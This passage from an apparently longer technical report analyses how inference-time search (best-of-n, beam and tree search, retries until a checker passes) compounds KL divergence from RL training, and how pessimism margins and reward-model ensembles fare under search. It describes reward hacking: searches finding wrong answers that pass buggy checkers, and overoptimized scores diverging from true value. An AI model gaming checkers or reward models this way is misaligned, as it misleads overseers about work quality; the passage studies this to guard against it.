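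Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested how much the scorer matters. They ran three small language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with beam widths from 1 to 4. A beam of width k produced k² candidates per step, so there was no selection at width 1. One scorer was a step-level reward model, and the other favored text with low perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the language model itself.

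| Model | Accuracy with perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Accuracy with step-level reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The same search therefore helped with one scorer and had no effect or did harm with the other. The standard errors at width 4 range from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so the individual declines are suggestive at best. The reward model's results were highest at the widest beam tested, so it is unknown at what width they would start to fall. In one subject, Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and incorrectly at width 4 with perplexity. The wrong answers consistently had better scores than the correct ones. In 44% of the selections in that subject, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 points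 apart, so the scorer barely distinguished them. A developer can check these margins without knowing the correct answers.

Dalal and colleagues also derive a formula for the largest useful pool of candidates. If one candidate is correct and better by Δ, and all scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ, the best of n − 1 wrong candidates gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from lucky errors. Setting this equal to Δ gives

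n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

A gap of 2.33 standard deviations corresponds to a pool of 16, or a beam width of 4. Dalal and colleagues interpret larger pools as harmful, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions, because independent normal errors can make search unreliable but not worse than sampling. In the example based on Joo and Klabjan, search hits a dead end 18% of the time at each step, compared with 75% for a random choice. If the decline for Llama is real, it is probably because perplexity systematically gives better scores to some kinds of wrong reasoning, such as fluent but empty steps. The formula also needs values for Δ and σ, which Dalal and colleagues did not measure, so a short trial comparing beam widths 1 and 2 on questions with known answers is a better guide.

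### Tree search as a weakening penalty

Monte Carlo tree search decides where to look next on the basis of what it has found so far. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is the best-known example. A network, here the trained policy π, proposes probabilities for the possible actions, and the program then runs N simulations of what might follow. Each simulation starts with the action that has the highest value of

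q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here q(a) is the current estimate of action a's value, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for actions that have a high probability under the trained policy and that few simulations have tried. After the simulations finish, the program picks an action with probability proportional to n(a).

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that this procedure approximately solves a penalized optimization problem much like the one in training. The proof has three steps. First, write the share of visits as

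v(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of actions, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. Substituting this into the selection rule turns it into

q(a) + λ × π(a)/v(a), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

Second, consider the objective

(average of q under v) − λ × KL(π‖v)

The objective's derivative with respect to v(a) is q(a) + λπ(a)/v(a), the quantity that the selection rule maximizes. Each simulation therefore goes to the action for which increasing the share would raise the objective fastest. Third, the shares must add up to one, so these derivatives are all equal at the optimum. An extra visit raises an action's share and lowers its derivative, which moves the shares toward that optimum. If the value estimates stay fixed, no share ends up further than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) from its optimal value.

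The penalty's strength, λ, falls as the search gets longer. With 10 actions and c = 1, it is 10/110, or 0.091, after 100 simulations and 100/10,010, or 0.010, after 10,000. Suppose the trained policy gives all 10 actions equal probability, and the search estimates that one of them is better by 0.1. At the optimum, this action's probability rises from 10% to 35% after 100 simulations, and to 91% after 10,000. If the advantage of 0.1 is an estimation error, the longer search follows that error about nine times in ten.

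λ can't be read the same way as β in training, because its divergence runs in the opposite direction, averaging over the trained policy instead of the new one. As a result, no action's probability falls to zero, and inferior actions lose probability more slowly. In the example with 10,000 simulations, the nine other actions keep a combined probability of 9%, compared with 0.04% under an ordinary KL penalty of the same strength.

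The penalty measures distance from the trained policy, and its formula doesn't include the reference policy. If training has already made an action far too likely, the penalty keeps the search close to that mistake. Even a well-behaved λ therefore doesn't measure how far the final system has moved from the reference policy.

UCT, an older form of tree search, gives a similar result with a different measure of distance and a penalty strength of c√(log N/(|A| + N)). Standard UCT uses no learned policy, so its penalty pulls toward choosing every action equally often.

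The theorem describes a single decision with fixed estimates, but in a real search the estimates change as the tree grows. To test the approximation, Grill and colleagues compared a program that used visit counts with one that used the exact solution. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, with at most 18 actions, the exact solution was much better at 5 simulations per move, and the two began to perform similarly at about 24. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) uses the exact solution throughout the tree, with the simpler strength c/√N, which is nearly the same when simulations greatly outnumber actions. The theorem doesn't cover a system that always returns the most visited action. In the example above, such a system would pick the favored action every time after only 100 simulations.

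For language models, the actions are usually reasoning steps that the model proposes. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical settings for math and logic as a constant of 1 to 4, 16 to 128 simulations, and a depth of 8 to 20 steps. With 10 candidate steps, λ would lie between about 0.08 and 0.62. These searches are shorter than AlphaZero's, but they make many decisions in a row, and by the chain rule the divergences from each decision add up.

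### Retries until a checker passes

Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct and f the checker's false-pass rate, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes. Assume for now that every correct answer passes. One draw then gives a correct passing answer with probability p and a wrong passing answer with probability (1 − p)f. The share of passing answers that are wrong is therefore

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

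*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same expression from Bayes' theorem. For a hard problem with p = 0.001 and a checker with f = 0.01, the share is 0.00999/0.01099, or 91%. Although the checker rejects 99% of wrong answers, most answers that pass are wrong because wrong answers are about a thousand times more common than correct ones before checking.

In this example, a single draw passes 1.1% of the time. With 100 retries, the chance of a pass rises to 67% (61% for a wrong answer and 6% for a correct one). With 1,000 retries a pass is almost certain, so a system that rarely answered now almost always gives a wrong answer. The ratio of wrong to correct answers stays at ten to one because every draw has the same odds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this for independent draws and also covers checkers that reject some correct answers.

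Retries can raise density ratios only up to a limit. If s is the chance that one draw passes, unlimited retries return each passing answer 1/s times as often as the reference policy does, and never return failing answers. In the example this factor is 91, which limits the KL divergence to log 91, or 4.5 nats. But the limit is loosest on the hardest problems, where s is smallest.

The constant ratio holds for one problem at a time. Over a mixture of problems, the share of wrong answers among those that pass rises with each retry, because the easy problems pass early and the hard ones remain. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. A quarter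 of wrong programs pass. Under these assumptions, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even when computation is free.

### Experiments with imperfect checkers

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly by generating at least 200 programs per task with each of several models on HumanEval, and 50 on a second set of tasks. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were really correct. For every model they examined, the share of wrong programs among those that passed grew with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models. When they set the harm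 of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

These models are old, but a better generator doesn't remove the problem. Iyengar found that f rises with the generator's ability. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes are subtle and affect only unusual inputs. The higher f is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that strong models have fewer wrong programs among those that pass. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model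 is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. On problems that the strong model rarely solves, however, its high f makes retries more dangerous. Because f depends on the generator, a developer who replaces the model has to measure f again.

Adding judges, a common way to strengthen a checker, works only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to two sets of questions. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less,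 and using nine verdicts improved accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

A strict checker can also lower the success rate when retries are few. In Iyengar's data on 492 real software problems, an agent solved 32.5% in a single attempt. Discarding patches to which a language model gave less than a 50% chance of being correct lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter also threw out good patches and there was no second attempt. Strict filtering helped only from about four attempts.

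All of these calculations treat f as a fixed property of the checker for a given model and problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) describes checker errors that follow patterns a search can learn. Ray tested an open-source math checker on 60 wrong answers designed to fool it. It accepted 10, all of one type, in which the expected number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Ray also built checkers with deliberate bugs and ran a simple search that tried different answer templates against them. For math, the search found a wrong answer that passed within two tries in 94 of 100 runs, and within four tries in all of them. Because the bugs were planted, these rates don't carry over to real checkers, but they show that f measured on ordinary samples can be far too low for a search that uses the checker's feedback to choose its next attempt, such as a procedure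 that rewrites a program over many rounds.

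## Combining training and search

In a deployed system, search starts from the trained policy, not from the reference policy as in the calculations so far. Training moved the chatbot in the opening example 8 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-64 then moves it 3.2 nats from the trained policy. If scores follow a normal distribution and search uses the same score as training, the final answers end up about 20.6 nats from the reference policy, more than the 11.2 nats from adding the two distances. The extra 9.4 nats come from a term that appears in neither the training logs nor the best-of-n formula.

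### The extra term

Call the trained policy π₁ and the distribution of final outputs after search π₂. For any output, the density ratio between the final system and the reference policy is a product:

π₂/π_ref = (π₂/π₁) × (π₁/π_ref)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the final outputs gives

total KL = KL(π₂‖π₁) + average, over outputs from π₂, of log(π₁/π_ref)

The training logs contain the same log ratio, but averaged over random answers from π₁. If training made high-scoring answers more likely, the answers search selects have larger log ratios than random ones.

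For a policy that reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem, log(π₁/π_ref) equals r/β − log Z, where Z is the same for every answer. The total is therefore

total KL = training KL + search KL + (mean score after search − mean score before search)/β

The last term is positive whenever search raises the score. Each point of improvement adds 1/β nats, so the same improvement adds more when the policy was trained with a weaker penalty. The formula holds for any kind of search, as long as the search KL is measured from the trained policy.

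We can check this with the two-answer example from earlier. Training with β = 0.25 raised the better answer's probability from 10% to 86% and moved the policy 1.58 nats from the original. Best-of-4 then returns that answer 99.96% of the time, which is a further 0.15 nats measured from the trained policy. But it also raises the mean score by 0.14 points, which adds another 0.56 nats, so the total distance from the original policy is about 2.3 nats.

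For the chatbot, suppose that the scores of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The training KL is then σ²/(2β²), so 8 nats means that σ/β = 4 and that training has raised the mean score by four standard deviations. The best of 64 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the extra term is 2.34 × 4 = 9.4 nats:

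8 + 3.2 + 9.4 ≈ 20.6 nats

For the one-in-a-billion harm discussed earlier, a divergence of 11.2 nats would still guarantee a rate below 57%, but a divergence of 20.6 nats would not. The harm may still be unlikely after search, since best-of-64 can raise the rate of any harm to at most 64 times the trained policy's rate. Search adds the extra nats by favoring answers that training had already made much more likely.

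A developer can measure the extra term without assuming normal scores or an exact solution. It is the average of log(π₁/π_ref) over the answers that search returns, minus the same average over random answers from the trained policy. In the normal example, these averages are 17.4 and 8 nats. Adding the best-of-n formula to the average for returned answers gives an upper bound on the total. The log ratios of returned answers in the example have a standard deviation of about 1.8 nats, so 100 questions give a standard error of about 0.2 nats, plus any error from differences between questions.

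The estimate of 9.4 nats is probably too high for a real system, because it is based on the assumption that the log ratio rises in exact proportion to the score. Real training also changes features of an answer that don't affect the score. If the log ratio and the score are both normal and have a correlation of ρ among the trained policy's answers to a question, the extra term is ρ × 9.4 nats.

### Why the spread matters

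The result is very different for a policy that developers train to imitate best-of-m, a common way to get the benefit of search without searching at every question. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes one such method and points out that the best-of-m policy and the exact solution belong to one family, in which training multiplies the reference probability of each answer by an increasing function of its score. That function is an exponential of the score for the exact solution, and for best-of-m it is a power of u, the answer's position in the reference policy's ranking.

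A perfect imitator of best-of-m returns an answer below position u with probability uᵐ. The best of n such answers is below u only if all n are, which has probability uᵐⁿ. Best-of-n on top of best-of-m is therefore exactly best-of-mn. Subtracting the separate KL values from the combined one leaves

[log mn − 1 + 1/(mn)] − [log m − 1 + 1/m] − [log n − 1 + 1/n] = (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n)

Training and search together always move the policy less than 1 nat further from the reference policy than the sum of their separate distances. For example, a policy that imitates best-of-m sampling and is 8 nats from the reference policy has an m of about 8,100. Applying best-of-64 sampling to that policy is equivalent to best-of-518,000 sampling from the reference policy, at a distance of 12.2 nats.

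*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces another method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, helps explain the difference. It shows that best-of-m is itself the exact solution of a KL-penalized problem, with a penalty of strength 1/(m − 1) and, when ties are negligible, a reward of log u. This reward cannot exceed zero, and the imitator's answers already rank near the top, so search can add little. In terms of the original normal scores, the imitator's answers have a standard deviation of only about 0.3σ, and best-of-64 raises their mean by about 0.9σ. The exact solution for the original score keeps the full standard deviation of σ, and best-of-64 raises its mean by 2.34σ.

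In general, the combined KL depends on how much the log density ratio from training varies between answers to the same question. A quantilizer is the extreme case. It multiplies the probability of every answer in the top fraction q by 1/q, so the log ratio doesn't vary and the KL values add. The table compares three policies that are all 8 nats from the reference policy before the developer adds best-of-64 with the same score.

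| Trained policy | Standard deviation of its log density ratio | Extra term | Total after best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 1/2,981 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 nats |
| Imitator of best-of-8,100 | about 1 nat | 1.0 nat | 12.2 nats |
| Exact solution, normal scores | 4 nats | 9.4 nats | 20.6 nats |

The divergence in the training logs would be the same for all three. A developer who also records the standard deviation of the log ratio can tell them apart before building any search. Long answers with many small, independent shifts in token probabilities tend to resemble the last row, because their log ratio is a sum of many small independent terms and so is roughly normal.

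### Other ways to combine limits

Two rounds of penalized training on the same score, where the second uses the result of the first as its reference, multiply the reference probability by exp(r/β₁) and then by exp(r/β₂). The combined policy is the exact solution for a single penalty β with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains the general principle in terms of energies, which are scores with the sign reversed. Adding energies multiplies the unnormalized densities. The paper treats fine-tuning and selection at deployment as two ways of pursuing the same combined energy. Two rounds with β = 1 therefore act like one round with β = 0.5.

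With normal scores, √KL is proportional to 1/β, so the square roots of the two divergences add. Two rounds of 8 nats each make 32 nats, not 16. Gao and colleagues assumed the same rule for repeated rounds of training, because it matched how divergence grew in their experiments. For search on a trained policy with normal scores, the rule gives an upper limit:

√(total KL) ≤ √(training KL) + √(search KL)

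The reason is that a search with a divergence of K nats cannot raise a normally distributed score by more than σ√(2K). With 8 nats from training and 3.2 from search, the total is at most 21.2 nats, and best-of-64 comes close to this limit. The 20-step search from the previous part adds 12.7 nats by itself. If the step scores are independent and normal, it raises the total score by 4.6 standard deviations. After 8 nats of training, the extra term is then 18.4 nats, which brings the total to 39 nats.

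Limits on the largest density ratio are easier to combine because they multiply, with no extra term. If no answer is more than M times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, best-of-n keeps every ratio below nM. For a quantilizer, M is 1/q, so the limit is n/q. With q = 1% and 64 draws, the limit is 6,400, so a harm with a reference probability of one in a billion stays below 6.4 in a million. The limit holds even if the same flawed score guides both training and search.

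A developer can also search with a different score from the one used in training. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ among answers to the same question, picking the best of 64 answers by the search score raises the training score by only ρ × 2.34 standard deviations, so the extra term is also multiplied by ρ. The chatbot's total is 15.9 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 11.2 at ρ = 0. The correlation has to be measured within a question because two reward models can both give low scores on hard questions and still rank the answers to any one question quite differently.

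### How much the extra divergence can cost

To see whether the choice of rule matters, take an invented curve for the gain in true value, with the shape that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n:

gain = d × (1 − 0.177d), where d = √KL

The gain peaks at 8 nats and returns to zero at 32. Suppose a developer has trained the chatbot to exactly this peak. Adding best-of-64 then lowers the gain by 3% if the divergences add, by 5% if the trained policy imitates best-of-m, and by 36% in the normal case. The step-by-step search, at 39 nats, would leave the chatbot worse than the reference policy.

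The developer could instead train less, so that the total KL after search stays within the intended limit. To end at 8 nats with best-of-64, the developer could train to 4.8 nats under simple addition, or 3.9 under the best-of-mn rule. In the normal case, training could use only 1.2 nats, which means making β about 2.6 times larger. The final mean score would be 3.9 standard deviations above the reference policy's, compared with 4 for training alone at 8 nats. Search does not raise the mean score at a fixed total KL, because the exact solution already has the highest mean score possible at its divergence. Search can still be useful as a substitute for training, or because its density ratios have a known limit.

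These percentages illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict any real system. Gao and colleagues needed different curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and nobody has established that total KL determines the true value when a system combines the two methods.

### Experiments that add search to trained models

Search is easy to add to a trained model. Liu, Shi and Sun note that best-of-n works with models trained by reinforcement learning and with models trained directly on preferences. But few experiments measure the effects of training and search both separately and together.

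WebGPT is the clearest early case of combining reinforcement learning with search. Nakano and colleagues compared models with and without reinforcement learning at three sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, sampling 4, 16 or 64 answers per question for the small, medium and large model respectively. As reported earlier, best-of-64 alone was preferred to the baseline in 68% of comparisons, and reinforcement learning alone in 58%. If these gains were independent and added up on the reward model's scale, the combination should win about 75% of comparisons with the same baseline. But reinforcement learning gave a slight advantage only without search, and the final system left it out.

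Nakano and colleagues suggest two explanations, a shared reward model and less varied answers, which correspond to different rows of the table above. If the shared reward model is the cause, search moves the trained policy's outputs far in a direction where the score is no longer reliable. The score still rises by a normal amount, but people don't prefer the result. If the loss of variety is the cause, search hardly changes the outputs and barely raises the score. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires measuring the change in the reward model's score as well as preference rates.

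There is some evidence for overoptimization. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data, and it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n but not reliably after reinforcement learning. They suggest that their main reward model may have been more robust to search than to reinforcement learning because its training data came mostly from models without reinforcement learning. Even so, much of the apparent gain from search disappeared when people judged the answers. According to Gui and colleagues, best-of-n beats a single draw with probability n/(n + 1) on the score it selects by. For n = 64 that is 98.5%, but people preferred the best-of-n answer 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from noise in human judgments rather than the reward model's errors.

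*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found that search still helped an image generator after training. The study tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a public text-to-image model, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a program that detects whether the requested objects appear. On 398 new prompts, two automatic judges decided whether each image was correct, and a vision-language model picked the best of 16 images.

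| Model | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.2% correct | 58.8% correct |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.0% correct | 77.8% correct |

Search removed about 30% of the failures in both cases. This probably differs from the WebGPT result partly because the picker was a different kind of model from the training reward, so it didn't repeat the same optimization. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and it is easier to judge whether an image contains the right objects than whether an answer is useful. No person checked the trained model's selected images. The vision-language judge alone would overstate the benefit of search. It passed 35% of the wrong images that the picker had chosen from the untrained model, compared with 19% of the wrong single images from the trained one. Requiring both judges to agree lowered these rates to 11% and 7%.

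### Pricing training in samples

Bhatnagar mainly asked how many images from the untrained model it takes to match one from the trained model. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one, it took 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10). With the vision-language model as picker, even 32 images were not enough.

The results don't fit using this number as the m in the best-of-mn rule, which would make best-of-16 on the trained model equivalent to best-of-120 on the untrained one. Going from 16 to 32 images raised the untrained model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 60.3%, so 120 images would be very unlikely to bring it to 77.8%. Training gave the picker better candidates than more draws from the untrained model could.

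The average also hides large differences between prompts. When a prompt didn't specify a position, a person looking through three untrained images found a correct one about as often as a single trained image was correct. When a prompt did specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight untrained ones for only 52% of prompts, compared with 92% for one trained image. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the untrained model failed in 128 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved half of these, succeeding about once in several hundred images. So although the typical sample-equivalent is 7.5, density ratios reach the hundreds for some kinds of output, and a developer who wants to bound rare harms cannot use the average as a limit.

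Bhatnagar also tested whether training reweights images uniformly. If training multiplied the weight of the images the reward favors by a fixed factor, the odds of a correct image should rise by a similar factor on every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation. The extra term from search can therefore vary widely between prompts, and a test-set average may not reveal the prompts where it is largest.

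### Lost diversity

Training often makes a model's answers more alike, which limits what search can add. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the fraction of tests its programs passed. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. On a second set of problems, the one-attempt rate rose from 21.1% to 26.8% and the 128-attempt rate fell from 51.0% to 49.3%. The trained model was more confident in its output, and Bagirov and colleagues conclude that training made some correct programs that were already unlikely almost unreachable.

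These declines are small, but they assume a perfect checker, and the loss can matter more with an imperfect one. If training removes the rare correct programs on a hard problem but leaves wrong ones that pass the tests, a larger share of the passing programs is wrong, and retries cannot reduce that share.

A stronger KL penalty may not preserve diversity. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) generated 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts, using a model trained on human-written summaries and a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning, although a measure of logical agreement showed no real difference. Raising β lowered the variety further, whereas under the exact solution a larger β should bring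 the policy closer to the more varied starting model. The result comes from one task and one 7-billion-parameter model, but it is a reason to measure diversity directly instead of inferring it from β. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model without reinforcement learning may be better when a developer plans to sample many answers and select among them.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the loss can be extreme. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. A basic form of reinforcement learning then raises the average score at every step, but the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero before it recovers. If training is to end within ε of the highest possible score, the lowest probability is exponentially small in 1/√ε. This happens even with perfect gradient estimates.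 A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is too weak to act until the probability has already fallen. A developer who stopped training at the lowest point would need an enormous number of samples to find an answer that best-of-16 on the starting model finds about 95% of the time.

Lower diversity reduces the further departure that search causes, but the departure caused by training remains. Lower diversity also doesn't guarantee a small extra term, because answers with similar wording can still differ by several nats in how much training changed their probability.

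### Reference resets

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose periodically replacing the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy and continuing training. Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to its latest reference and prevents the best answers from vanishing. Over many rounds, the policy still reaches the highest possible score. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that these resets help in practice because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate the objective as training goes on, which slows progress.

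The logged divergence starts again from zero after each reset, which is a problem for a developer who relies on the penalty as a precaution. Suppose scores are normal and each of four rounds uses a penalty with σ/β = 1. Each round logs a divergence of 0.5 nats, for a sum of 2 nats. But the four values of 1/β add up, so the final policy has σ/β = 4, the same as the chatbot in the running example, and its divergence from the original reference is 8 nats. After k equal rounds, the total divergence is k² times the divergence logged in one round.

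The same thing happens when a developer trains each new model on the results of search with the previous one. Sessa and colleagues deliberately use the best-of-mn rule by repeatedly training a model to imitate best-of-2 of a moving reference, which avoids having to choose a large n in advance. They used this method for Google's Gemma 1.1 models. The repeated rounds had no built-in stopping point, and in their experiments the divergence from the original reference rose steadily during training. The trade-off between score and divergence was about the same as for a single round with a larger n.

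Four rounds of training that each perfectly imitate best-of-16 produce the same policy as best-of-65,536 from the original reference. Each round moves the policy 1.8 nats from that round's reference, but the final policy is 10.1 nats from the original. If the developer then deploys the model with best-of-64, density ratios relative to the original reference can reach 4.2 million, which can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion harm to 0.4%. Someone who counted only the last round of training and the search at deployment would multiply 16 by 64 and expect a probability of at most about one in a million. Real imitation is imperfect, so the actual ratios can be higher or lower.

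Resets can also improve safety. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) found that resets led training toward flatter regions, where small changes to the model hardly affect the score, and that the reward model was more accurate there. The paper's theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong. Collecting new human judgments between rounds helps too, because each round then optimizes a score with partly different errors. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over the rounds as the reward models improved, with diminishing gains after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, although it left less room for optimization.

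*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the training reward rose steadily while performance on held-out tasks fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, as the policy moved further from a frozen reference. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and either tightening β or stopping earlier, because resetting it weakens the tie to the original model. A developer who does reset the reference can keep a copy of the original and continue to measure the policy's divergence from it. Lambert notes that the divergence of best-of-n can be computed relative to any policy, so the developer can also measure the final search's outputs against that copy.

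## Checking whether pessimism margins and side-effect penalties survive the search

A pessimism margin or an impact penalty changes the score that training maximizes, so the developer has to check whether the adjusted score is still cautious for the output that search picks. Measuring how far the outputs have moved from the reference policy doesn't show this. Suppose a margin is large enough for 95% of answers. If the errors are independent, 96% of searches over 64 answers will include at least one answer for which the margin is too small, and search favors those answers.

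### How large a margin must be

Suppose a reward model's score equals the true value plus a normally distributed error, and the developer knows the standard deviation of that error, called the standard error. A margin of m standard errors holds for an answer if the score minus the margin is no higher than the true value. It fails when the error exceeds m standard errors, which has a probability of at most exp(−m²/2). The probability that it fails for at least one of n answers is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, or n × exp(−m²/2). Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the sum to 5% gives a margin that holds for all n answers with 95% confidence:

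m = √(2 log(n/0.05))

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this bound for best-of-n with a group of reward models. The table compares it with the exact requirement for independent errors, first for normal errors and then for a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). All margins are in standard errors.

| Draws | Union bound | Exact, normal errors | Exact, heavy-tailed errors |
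|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.64 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 3.78 | 3.16 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 35 |

With normally distributed errors, the required margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because large errors are rare. But if a developer chose a margin of 2.45 for single answers and later adds best-of-64, the margin fails for at least one candidate 37% of the time.

In the formula, n is the total number of scores that the search compares. Best-of-4 at each of 20 steps compares 80 scores and needs a margin of 3.84. If the developer measured the standard error on answers from the reference policy, the margin also has to account for training, because training has already selected for favorable errors. In that case n × M replaces n, where M is the trained policy's largest density ratio, because density ratios multiply. For the policy described earlier that imitates best-of-8,100, adding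 best-of-64 raises the margin to 5.7.

Some searches use earlier scores to choose their next candidates. Afrin and Shihab show that the bound still applies if, given everything the search has seen so far, the errors remain just as small on average and large errors remain just as rare. A tree search can break this condition because when it extends a branch that scored too high, the next steps are likely to score too high for the same reason.

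When the margin bounds the estimation error in both directions, the chosen answer is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the best candidate's margin. This is because the chosen answer's true value is at least its adjusted score, which is at least the best candidate's adjusted score, and that score is at most two margins below the best candidate's true value. However, if every candidate has the same standard error, the margin lowers every score by the same amount, and search returns the same answer as it would without a margin. The margin then helps only in deciding whether that answer is good enough to return.

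### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

The union bound still holds when the candidates' errors are correlated, because it doesn't require independence. Correlation usually reduces the margin needed. If a reward model overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, a margin of 1.64 covers all of them, and the error doesn't change which answer scores highest.

Correlation between reward models is a bigger problem for a margin based on their disagreement. Suppose five models each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors on the same answer is 0.5. The variance of their average error is

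1/5 + (4/5) × 0.5 = 0.6

so the true standard error is 0.77. Shared errors cause no disagreement, so the five scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.71. Dividing by √5, which is correct for independent errors, gives an estimate of 0.32. A developer who subtracts 3.78 times this estimate is really using a margin of 1.5 standard errors, which fails for at least one of 64 candidates 98% of the time.

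In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors that all four models share. More data on how the models disagree can't show how much error they share, because if the true value of some answers were lower by h and every model's error on them were higher by h, all the scores would stay the same. The developer needs an outside check, such as human ratings or problems with known answers.

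Heavy tails can require much larger margins, as the last column of the table shows. If the developer knows only the standard deviation of the errors, 64 draws can require a margin of about 36 standard errors. Afrin and Shihab also derive a bound that requires no assumption about the tail, for scores with a fixed range. In their test on grade-school math problems, with 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance, the bound was never below the largest possible error.

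The developer can avoid these assumptions by running the search on several hundred questions with known true values and counting failures, where the returned answer's true value is below its adjusted score. If the true failure rate is at the 5% target, a test with 300 questions measures it with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Repeating the test at n = 1, 8 and 64 shows whether failures become more common as the search grows. If the score and the true value are on different scales, the developer can instead check whether the true value of the returned answers starts to fall as n grows.

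### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran an early test of pessimism with language models. They adapted the setup from Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their ensemble had five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

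They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. The last two are cautious because an answer gains little or nothing when only one model overrates it.

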